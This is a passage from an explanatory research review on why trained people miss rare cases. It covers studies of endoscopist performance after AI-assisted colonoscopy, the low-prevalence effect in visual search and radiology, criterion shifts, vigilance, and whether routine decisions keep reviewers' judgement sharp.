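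Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using detection software in late 2021, when a trial determined which days the software was on. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in about the three months before it arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to give staff time to get used to it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

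The 19 endoscopists had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also continued to do almost half of their colonoscopies without the software. If they lost skill, they lost it within three months while still practising it regularly, and nothing in the research on skill decay would lead one to expect that. A change of habit is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it.

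The results with the software on are revealing. In the same three months, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with its help (186 of 734). That is better than the 22.4% they managed without it, but lower than the 28.4% they had managed before they ever had it. In an earlier randomised trial the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the Polish centres to around 34%. So something seems to have pulled down both rates. Either the endoscopists were looking less carefully whether or not the software was on, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas to find. (The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could also be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after adjustment.)

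There is good reason to suspect that changes in the patients or the pace of work affected the results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested this increase in workload as a possible explanation in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025). Budzyń and colleagues also list it as a limitation. They had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting each bowel, which would have been the most direct sign of hurry, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

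The fall was also uneven. The rate at the centre that started highest dropped from 39.7% to about 28%, while the rate at the one that started lowest went from 21.7% to about 21%. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change well within chance. An unusually high score is often partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this regression to the mean could explain the large drops at the better centres. It can't easily explain the overall fall, since nobody chose the four centres for having done unusually well that autumn.

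In a letter to the journal about the result, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that endoscopists had shifted their effort rather than simply lost ability. With software to detect polyps, they might give less attention to each frame of video and more to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less when the software was on. They inferred that users wait for the markings instead of searching for themselves. This fits the idea of a changed habit, but Troya and colleagues measured eye movements during assistance, while the Polish result concerns performance without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

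### A Japanese centre where detection held up

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found the opposite over a much longer period. They studied one Japanese centre, which had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms, from January 2021 to December 2023. They matched patients examined with the software to similar patients examined without it, forming two equal groups with 4,712 patients in total. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists carried out these colonoscopies.

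Okumura and colleagues divided the endoscopists into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced, and low detectors, who had found them in fewer. They used a running total to track whether each group's detection improved or worsened. In colonoscopies without the software, the high detectors kept improving and the low detectors showed no significant change.

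| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Four centres in Poland | One centre in Japan |
| Endoscopists | 19 | 53 |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before the software, 648 after | 2,356 |
| Period | About six months | Three years |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline |
| Strong detectors without the software | Fell most | Kept improving |

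The simplest way to reconcile the two findings is that the fall in the Polish study had little to do with the endoscopists' ability. The backlog may have brought in patients with fewer adenomas or left less time for each patient. Okumura and colleagues compared matched patients examined with and without the software over the same three years, so a sudden change in the mix of patients would have biased their comparison less.

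Both results may also be right about different periods. Endoscopists who have just started using an AI assistant may be less attentive whenever it is off for the first few months, then learn to adjust. Budzyń and colleagues stopped counting after three months, so they could not have seen a later recovery. A brief dip might also barely show in a three-year trend. The Polish study included only 19 endoscopists, so a few of them performing poorly that winter could also have shifted the overall figure.

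The endoscopists' starting level doesn't help to explain why the Polish and Japanese results differ. If anything, it makes the disagreement sharper, because strong detectors lost most in Poland and gained in Japan. Experience doesn't help either. An editorial published with the Japanese study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the Polish drop as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish team studied no inexperienced endoscopists and found no significant link between detection and years since medical school.

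The same editorial points out that some of the Japanese researchers had developed detection software, and that they studied a single centre. Neither study followed endoscopists elsewhere who never received the software, so they can't show how detection would have changed over the same months without it. The strong detectors in Japan may have improved because they learned from the software, or because people who do hundreds of colonoscopies often get better.

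The endoscopists in the Japanese study worked both with and without the software throughout the three years. They never stopped practising unaided detection, which may be why they kept the skill. The result therefore doesn't show that people can rely on software all the time and keep their skill, and it offers little reassurance to an employer whose reviewers see only what the software has flagged.

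### Large lesions and newer studies

Most adenomas are small and harmless for years. The larger and more advanced ones are closer to the serious cases this report is about, and the Polish study found no evidence of a decline in how often endoscopists detected them. Budzyń and colleagues counted 0.062 advanced adenomas per unaided colonoscopy before the AI software was introduced and 0.063 after. The endoscopists found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, since the confidence interval for advanced adenomas allows for a change of almost half in either direction, but they don't show that doctors miss dangerous growths more often after using AI.

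In the Japanese data, Henry and East (2026) noticed that endoscopists working without the software found more large adenomas and more cancers than those working with it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, they suggested that the software distracts endoscopists by drawing attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team counted 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the team thought that endoscopists were unlikely to have overlooked them and that an unmeasured difference between the two groups of patients was a more likely explanation.

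That is a reasonable answer, but if matching failed to make the groups alike in how many had cancer, it may have failed for small adenomas too. The finding that unaided detection held up over time is less vulnerable to this problem than a direct comparison between rooms, if the mix of patients in the unaided rooms stayed much the same for three years.

According to the reply, which also cites newer work, the studies differ too much in length, participants and method to settle the matter. In one of them, a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, trainees who used the software early in their training did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. This doesn't count for or against the Polish result, because learning a skill with software is a different problem from keeping one that a doctor already has.

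*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) had a much stronger design. It compared US veterans' medical facilities that had received the software at random with others that had not. Detection improved where the software was available, and the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports that it improved for endoscopists of every level. Half of the endoscopists who answered a survey complained of too many false positives, and some worried about over-reliance. Because the endoscopists had the software available, the trial measured their performance with it and cannot show whether their unaided skill rose, fell or stayed the same.

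### Finding the cause

Pilots who had done less manual flying were worse at it, and endoscopists in Poland found fewer adenomas after a period of working with software. Neither observation identifies the cause. The endoscopists may have been hurrying, waiting for prompts the software was no longer giving, or seeing healthier patients. Long-haul pilots may have lost some skill, or their aircraft may be harder to hold steady. Of the professionals described here, only the pilots whom Mengelkoch and colleagues grounded for four months had their skill measured before and after a known period without any practice.

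The evidence from pilots is more convincing than the evidence from colonoscopy, because three teams using different aircraft and different measures found weaknesses in skills that pilots seldom used, and long experience did little to protect them. But most of it concerns how precisely pilots handle an aircraft, and Casner and colleagues, who examined judgement most closely, had the fewest participants. The colonoscopy studies are about recognition, which is what screeners and message reviewers do, but their two main results disagree. Adenomas are also common, found in about a quarter of patients, so endoscopists get steady practice at finding them that reviewers of rare threats never get.

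Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists would work for one period with the software and another without it, in random order. Such a trial would control for changes in patients and workload, and show whether using the software makes endoscopists worse when it is off. To find out why, the researchers could also time each inspection to see whether endoscopists were rushing, and retest them without any hurry on recorded colonoscopies whose lesions were already known.

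## Why do well-practised people still miss rare cases?

Lack of practice can't explain every missed case, although some pilots and endoscopists may have lost some skill that way. Volunteers in a search experiment learn what to look for and then practise for an hour or more, so they have no time to forget. They still miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They showed volunteers pictures of overlapping objects on a noisy background, similar to an X-ray of a packed suitcase, and asked whether each picture contained a tool. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe reported in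 *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) that false alarms fell as misses rose, a sign that volunteers had adopted a stricter criterion, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a tool.

Few experimenters test targets that appear less than 1% of the time, because a volunteer would have to look at more than 2,000 pictures to see 20 of them. Some evidence comes from a video game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these 30 kinds only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some players may never have learned what the rarest items looked like, so the 27% probably reflects missing knowledge as well as a stricter criterion.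 The result also suggests that a message reviewer who regularly sees one kind of threat could still be poor at catching another.

### When to stop looking and when to raise the alarm

A baggage screener examines one object after another and decides whether each looks enough like a gun to raise the alarm. If none does, the screener must eventually stop looking and clear the bag. Researchers describe these decisions with two thresholds. The identification threshold is how much evidence a person needs before calling an object a target, and the quitting threshold is how long they search before giving up. A screener may look straight at a gun and take it for a hairdryer if their identification threshold is strict, or clear the bag before looking at the gun if their quitting threshold is low.

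Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested whether people miss rare targets simply because they get used to answering "absent" quickly. If so, people should also rush their "present" answers when targets are very common. In an experiment where 98% of the simulated bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms but didn't answer "present" any faster.

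In another experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually lowered prevalence from 100% to zero and raised it again over 1,000 trials. As targets became rarer, people demanded more evidence before they answered "present" and spent less time searching before they answered "absent". Their sensitivity did not change. Both changes lagged behind the true prevalence, so people seem to have relied on how often they had seen targets recently.

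Researchers disagree about how much each threshold contributes. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students a hard search task in which 10% of displays contained a target. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" were much more accurate (r = 0.79), which suggests that early quitting matters a good deal. But Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, describe an experiment by Hout and colleagues in which people did worse on rare targets even though they could not stop early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also attributes the effect to something other than early quitting, at least in searches where the display changes. The balance may well depend on the task, because a reviewer with a one-line message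 has nowhere left to look, unlike a screener with a crowded suitcase.

In most jobs, reviewers also have little information for deciding when to stop searching. They rarely learn what they missed, but they do know how long they took to find the targets they found. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, controlled this time by choosing when to secretly insert a target near where a person was looking. The average time people took to find targets affected how long they searched other displays before giving up. A screener who has found only obvious guns might therefore learn to stop too soon to find a hidden one.

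In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff proposed a simpler explanation, that people see the rare target but press the "absent" key out of habit. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Peltier and Becker report that other researchers could not replicate this result, and that Mitroff later co-authored a paper that found the effect.

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* offers a better clue that people can still recognise the targets. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, the researchers didn't ask whether a target was present. They asked people to pick the object most similar to a target, even when the display had no target. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect without any training. The new instruction removes the option of answering "absent", so people can't give up early or reject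 the best candidate for lack of evidence. They could hardly have improved at once if they had forgotten what a target looked like.

### Sixty-two comparisons

The largest meta-analysis of the effect confirms that rarity mainly changes the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison paired a search task at medium prevalence (40% to 60%) with a similar task at low prevalence (1% to 30%, but mostly 2% to 5%).

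Caruso and colleagues measured the differences using Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative number means people were stricter when targets were rare.

| Measure | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
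| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

A g of −1.80 is a very large effect. If people's criteria follow a normal distribution, the average person searching for rare targets is stricter than about 96% of people searching for common ones. The average difference in sensitivity is small and could be zero. The last column shows that this difference may still vary by task, and some tasks could involve a real loss of sensitivity.

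The shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller than −1.80. Small, imprecise studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, and a formal test for this pattern was significant (p = 0.013). This can happen when journals favour striking results and researchers don't submit weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are the more likely reason, but they could not check directly because they included only published, peer-reviewed work. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because of missing data. Some of their calculations, however, tended to underestimate the effect. Publication bias might have inflated the average, but it is unlikely to have created an effect this large and consistent.

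The shift was also larger when prevalence fell further, by 0.054 for every percentage point. A fall from 50% to 2% should therefore produce a shift about 1.2 larger than a fall from 50% to 25%. On this linear trend, a further fall from 2% to one gun in 300,000 items would add only about 0.1. Extending the trend to airports would be unwise, though, because the results from the luggage game suggest a larger effect and very few studies tested prevalence below 1%.

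In these experiments, rarity made people stricter about what they counted as a case, while their ability stayed much the same. But the experiments were all short compared with a career, so they can't show what happens to the ability of a person who sees no genuine case for two years.

### Why a stricter criterion can be reasonable

A person who wants to be right as often as possible should become stricter when targets are rare. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for a given prevalence p:

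c = (ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k) ÷ d′

Here k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and ln is the natural logarithm. If both errors are equally bad, the best c is zero at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, it is 2.3 for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are genuine. A reviewer who kept c at zero would miss 16 of them and raise about 1,570 false alarms. With c at 2.3, the same reviewer would raise only five false alarms but miss 90 genuine cases. Total errors would fall from nearly 1,600 to 95, but the reviewer would be almost useless for finding serious cases. Keeping c at zero is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

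An employer may well think that a missed gun is thousands of times worse than a needless bag search. But reviewers experience the delays and annoyed passengers that false alarms cause, while the harm from a miss usually falls on someone else, much later. So even a skilled, conscientious reviewer can settle on a criterion for flagging bags that the employer would never have chosen.

### Radiologists and airport officers

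Experts also miss rare cases. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with 14 radiologists who had 5 to 30 years of experience. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case during normal work. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing that it was a study.

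| | In ordinary work, about 1% cancers | In the study session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

In ordinary work the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. So the cancers were visible to people with the same training, from the same department. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening.

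That estimate depends on rarity being the only important difference between the two settings, but false alarms also had different consequences. In the study session, nobody had to call a healthy woman back for more tests, so the radiologists were freer to report anything doubtful. Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. That is a reply to the suggestion that they didn't care in the clinic, but false alarms still mattered more there. Both rarity and the consequences of false alarms would make the radiologists stricter in the clinic about what they reported, and neither implies lost skill.

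The criterion may not explain the whole gap. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the rates in the table, is about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the study session. Shorter searches or interruptions in the clinic could explain the lower d′ there. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 50 cancers. Each planted case went to only one radiologist, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole department as one reader in the clinical half.

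Airport officers show a similar pattern. Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained TSA officers five sets of simulated bags, and forbidden items were rare in every set except the fourth. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers found threats better in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice might explain some of that improvement. But the officers had just finished their training, so skill decay can't explain the poor results in the first three sets.

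Cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, also miss a larger share of abnormal samples when such samples are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a paper on planting known cases as a remedy, notes that drivers overlook road hazards more often when hazards are uncommon. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far they shifted their decision criteria.

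### Paying people to find rare targets

If reviewers become too reluctant to report a target because false alarms have worse consequences for them than misses, an employer might try paying them to find rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues asked volunteers to search for any of three targets, which appeared at different rates. In one experiment the rarer targets earned more points, and in another all three earned the same. Each experiment had 36 participants, who received entries in a £25 lottery for their points.

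In one experiment, people found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets were worth more. Prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. But the stakes were very small, so the experiment doesn't show that a large reward would fail.

Earlier studies conflict on whether reward helps people find rare targets. Navalpakkam and colleagues found that a higher reward could restore detection, but results from Won and Leber, and from Clark and Gilchrist, contradicted this. Wolfe and colleagues let people collect as many targets as they liked from each display, with no time limit, and found that they preferred the most valuable targets however rare these were. Reward may help more when people can choose to keep looking than when their time is limited.

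It is unclear what the evidence on reward means for radiologists, who already have strong reasons to want to find a cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the effect of rarity, and that telling oneself the target is important does not overcome it. The evidence suggests that incentives can shift people's priorities somewhat, but employers should not count on them to cancel the effect.

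### When rarity makes people less strict

Some experiments have found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants who continued to see as many blue dots as before did not change how they judged the colours.

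Levari and colleagues could not easily prevent this drift. It happened even when they told people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for being consistent. They found the same drift in judgements that are closer to a reviewer's work. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the last experiment, people read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided which to allow. When unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier.

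A message reviewer who drifts this way would start to escalate ordinary anger as a threat. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 reads 10,000 messages, ten of which are serious. If the reviewer's c fell from 0 to −0.3, they would catch nine serious messages on average instead of 8.4, but would escalate about 830 more harmless ones.

Both drifts are changes in criterion, and feedback helps to explain which of them occurs. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Each participant did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and less strict when they didn't, but their sensitivity barely changed.

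Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback track their mistakes, while people without it track how often they call a case genuine. Take a reviewer who judges 100 cases with a d′ of 2 and a c of zero. If 50 cases are genuine, the reviewer makes about eight misses and eight false alarms. If only ten are genuine, the reviewer makes about two misses and 14 false alarms. With feedback, the reviewer learns that nearly all the mistakes are false alarms and becomes more reluctant to call a case genuine. Without feedback, the reviewer knows only that the share of cases they call genuine has fallen from 50% to 23%. They may suspect that they are missing genuine cases and start to accept weaker evidence.

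Researchers have since compared feedback with no feedback in several other tasks. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, 106 with feedback and 98 without. Caruso and colleagues describe such comparisons for road hazards, blood cells and skin lesions.

| Task with rare targets | With feedback after each case | Without feedback |
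|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a dot is blue | Stricter | Less strict |
| Finding a T among Ls | More misses | More false alarms, no reliable change in misses |
| Spotting road hazards | Stricter | No low-prevalence effect |
| Identifying cancerous blood cells | Stricter, experts included | No significant shift |
| Classifying skin lesions | Stricter | Slightly less strict |

In the meta-analysis, too, the shift towards strictness was larger in studies that gave feedback after every case than in studies that gave none, by about 0.97 in Hedges' g. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86, and the two groups of studies also differed in other ways. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of cases had no reliable effect, but that result comes from a single publication.

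The content of feedback seems to matter more than whether people receive it. Schwark and colleagues sometimes falsely told people who had correctly cleared a display that they had missed a target. These people then reported targets more readily, with more hits and more false alarms. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues gave people feedback that exaggerated their misses, which reversed the usual effect.

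People can also stay strict after the feedback that made them strict has stopped, as participants did when Lyu and colleagues gave them feedback and then withdrew it. In a second experiment, people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, and those who had received feedback did not widen the category at all after the feedback stopped.

Reviewers are therefore most likely to become stricter when they know that serious cases are rare and hear about their false alarms. Many reviewers work under these conditions and seldom find out about their misses. No experiment described here tested exactly this one-sided feedback. Evans's radiologists were strict in their ordinary work, where they get only limited feedback.

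Reviewers are more likely to drift towards escalating too much when they get no feedback, the category has a vague boundary, and serious cases have become rarer. A new message reviewer might face all three conditions after moving from a training course full of serious threats to a queue with hardly any. This drift is less likely when screening bags for guns, because a bag either contains a gun or does not, whereas messages range gradually from bad jokes to real plans.

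### Fading attention

Rarity can make even a fresh reviewer demand more evidence before flagging a case, whereas the vigilance decrement is a decline in detection over a long spell of watching. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this decline in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators had to watch for faint, infrequent signals for hours. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

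In Mackworth's clock test, anyone who looked away at the wrong second missed the signal and could not see it again. Wolfe contrasts such tasks with medical and baggage screening, where the image stays up until the expert moves on. A radiologist whose attention drifts for a moment can look again, so the clock test results may not apply to screening.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested a possible remedy in a trial of nearly 1.2 million women at 46 breast-screening centres in England, where two people read each woman's mammograms. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, both are most tired when they reach the last cases. The researchers had the second reader go through some batches in the opposite order, so that at least one reader would see each case while relatively fresh. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and in 0.87% when they were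 the same, a difference well within chance.

The confidence interval was consistent with at most about four extra cancers detected per 10,000 women. The simplest explanation is that readers' detection did not fall much within a batch of typically about 35 cases. The trial is weaker evidence about someone who watches a live video feed for hours. But it shows that an effect found in a laboratory task with brief signals may not lead to a useful remedy in a job where people can take their time.

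People who are good at staying alert are only slightly better at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker gave students a separate 15-minute vigilance test, in which they watched a stream of letters and pressed a key whenever an X followed an A. How well students sustained their performance on this test explained about 8% of the variation in how well they found rare targets (r = 0.29). Their accuracy in the same search task when targets were common explained about 45% (r = 0.67). Rest breaks may help a reviewer whose attention fades, but they would not correct a criterion for flagging cases that is too strict from the start of the shift.

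### What one missed case can tell an employer

A single missed threat can't show whether a message reviewer has become worse at recognising serious threats (a lower d′) or now needs stronger evidence before flagging one (a higher c). For a reviewer who starts with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, a fall in d′ to 1 and a rise in c to 0.5 each raise the miss rate from 16% to 31%. One miss therefore roughly doubles the odds of either change relative to no change, but it doesn't make one change more likely relative to the other.

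The employer needs other evidence to decide whether a reviewer missed a serious case because of a stricter criterion or decayed skill. Dozens of experiments show that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets are rare, often within an hour. The same pattern appears in experienced radiologists and newly trained officers. There is much less evidence that reviewers lose the ability to recognise serious cases while they continue to judge harmless ones. Without a test of the reviewer's sensitivity, a stricter criterion explains the miss at least as well as decayed skill does.

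## Do frequent low-stakes decisions keep judgement sharp?

A reviewer who has not seen a serious case for a year has probably made thousands of small decisions in that time. A message reviewer, for example, may have hidden insults, warned users, or asked a colleague about an ambiguous joke. Employers would benefit if this routine work also kept the reviewer ready for a serious threat.

A test of that idea could compare two reviewers who finish the same training with the same sensitivity (d′) and then see no serious cases for a year. One makes small decisions every week while the other does unrelated work. If small decisions maintain judgement, the reviewer who made them should have a higher d′ when the next serious case arrives. Even if small decisions preserve d′, they could still make the reviewer's criterion too strict.

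The evidence on this is mostly indirect. It suggests that small decisions are likely to help only under four conditions:

- They depend on the same cues as the large decision. A cue is a detail that helps to tell serious cases from harmless ones, such as a named target or a date.
- They include some positive or borderline cases, since clearing harmless cases is practice only at clearing.
- The reviewer finds out whether each decision was right.
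- The reviewer makes a real effort to decide.

### Occasional use of manual skills

The nearest evidence to a direct test comes from manual skills. Tatel compared studies in which people had some opportunity to use a skill during the gap, such as earlier retests, simulator access or work placements, with studies that reported none. Accuracy declined 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly in the studies with occasional use (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.11). The estimate was also 0.06 for scores that mix speed and accuracy (0.00 to 0.13), but only 0.02 for speed (−0.08 to 0.13), so occasional use may not have helped speed.

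A slowdown of 0.06 would remove most of the usual monthly loss of 0.08. However, the studies with occasional use also started from a larger loss. Tatel's model predicts these losses of accuracy after t months, in standard deviations:

no reported use: 0.21 + 0.08t

occasional use: 0.80 + 0.02t

At six months, the predicted loss is 0.69 without occasional use and 0.92 with it. The two are equal after about ten months, and at a year the losses are 1.17 without occasional use and 1.04 with it. These predictions would mean that occasional practice makes people worse for most of the first year, which is hard to believe. The studies that allowed it probably differed in other ways, perhaps by using tasks that people forget quickly at first. They also supplied only 83 of the 829 accuracy results. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the published version of the analysis, therefore describes occasional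 use as only a possible influence on the rate of decay.

The true benefit might be larger than the estimate. Tatel suspects that many experimenters didn't report opportunities to practise, so some people counted as having no practice may have had some. But anyone who did practise was using the skill on which they were later tested. It is much less clear that a reviewer who deals with insults is practising how to recognise a credible threat.

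### The same cues

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein asked when professionals can trust their intuition. Kahneman had long documented errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They agreed that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned. People can develop it only where valid cues exist and they have enough opportunity to learn them, through long practice and "rapid and unequivocal" feedback. Without these conditions, experience may make people confident without making them skilled.

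One of their examples shows why the cues matter. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by questioning the nurses about particular incidents. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who practised on an adult ward would therefore have been learning to rely on some cues that are misleading in babies.

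Message reviewers could have the same problem. Suppose that most minor abuse is angry, while people who plan violence tend to write calmly. A reviewer who handles abuse all week would learn to look for anger, which would not help much in recognising a plan. An employer can check for this by comparing past serious cases with routine ones.

Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals are often skilled at only some parts of their job. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors who are good with figures such as unpaid customer bills may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Both examples suggest that routine work doesn't automatically prepare people for the unusual case, although hail and fraud may simply be harder to predict.

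When small and large cases do share cues, practice can carry over to unfamiliar cases. In *Training Complex Judgment*, Helsdingen (2008) asked 64 people to read descriptions of crimes and rate, from 1 to 100, how urgently the police should deal with each. The correct rating depended on four cues: whether the victim was injured or dead, whether the offender used a firearm, whether the crime was a burglary or a violent hold-up, and whether the police already knew the offender. Participants rated 32 crimes and saw the correct answer after each. They then rated eight new crimes without feedback. The new crimes had different stories but the same cues.

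Half of the participants practised in random order. The others practised in blocks that began with the most important cue and gradually added the rest. The groups did about equally well during practice, but on the new crimes the average error was 10.8 points after random order and 15.1 after blocked order (d = 0.63). The random group's average error during practice was 16.9 points, so what they learned helped them with the new crimes.

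Carlson and Yaure (1990), in *Practice Schedules and the Use of Component Skills in Problem Solving*, found something similar with logic. People practised short calculations and then solved larger problems that required them. In two experiments, those who had practised in random order did better on the larger problems. Practice on small parts can therefore help with a larger task, at least when the task consists of those parts.

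These experiments tested how people learn a skill, whereas reviewers need to retain one they already have. Helsdingen's participants were novices who took the final test a few minutes after practising. But in an experiment by Shea and Morgan, described in Schmidt and Bjork's *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (1992), random practice of arm movements still had an advantage ten days later. The wider evidence is disputed. Two meta-analyses of sports and other large movements by Ammar and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend mixed practice in general, and other researchers have called the first analysis unreliable.

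### Enough positive cases

Most reviewers already see their cases in a mixed order, so advice to avoid blocks helps them little. Their difficulty is that the mixture contains almost no serious cases. In another, more relevant experiment by Helsdingen, 54 participants learned to rate six types of case from 96 examples. One group practised in blocks, a second saw all six types equally often in random order, and a third saw them in random order but about as often as each might occur in real life. For injury cases, the most common type made up 45% of the third group's examples and the rarest 3%, or about three cases. Everyone then took a test in which all the types were about equally common.

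| Practice | Average error during practice | Average error on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked order | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Random order, all types equally common | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Random order, real-life frequencies | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Practising with real-life frequencies, which the military calls "train as you fight", brought no clear benefit over blocked practice in this study. Helsdingen suggests that the participants had too few chances to learn the rare types. This is plausible, but average errors can't show whether the mistakes were concentrated among those types.

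The comparison between the two random orders is also uncertain. *The effects of practice schedule on learning a complex judgment task*, the published paper by Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merrienboer, reports in its abstract that random order beat both alternatives. In the thesis, only its advantage over blocked order was statistically significant. The two random orders differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is not small, but with 18 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. If the difference is real, an ordinary queue is a poor way to practise rare cases, even when the reviewer learns the answer to every case.

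Buist and colleagues (2011) studied 120 American radiologists who had together read nearly 784,000 screening mammograms, and compared how much each radiologist read in one year with their accuracy in the next. Those who read more raised fewer false alarms but found about the same share of cancers. Radiologists who concentrated on screening found a smaller share of cancers and raised fewer false alarms than those who also did a good deal of diagnostic work, in which the woman already has a symptom or a suspicious image and cancer is much more common.

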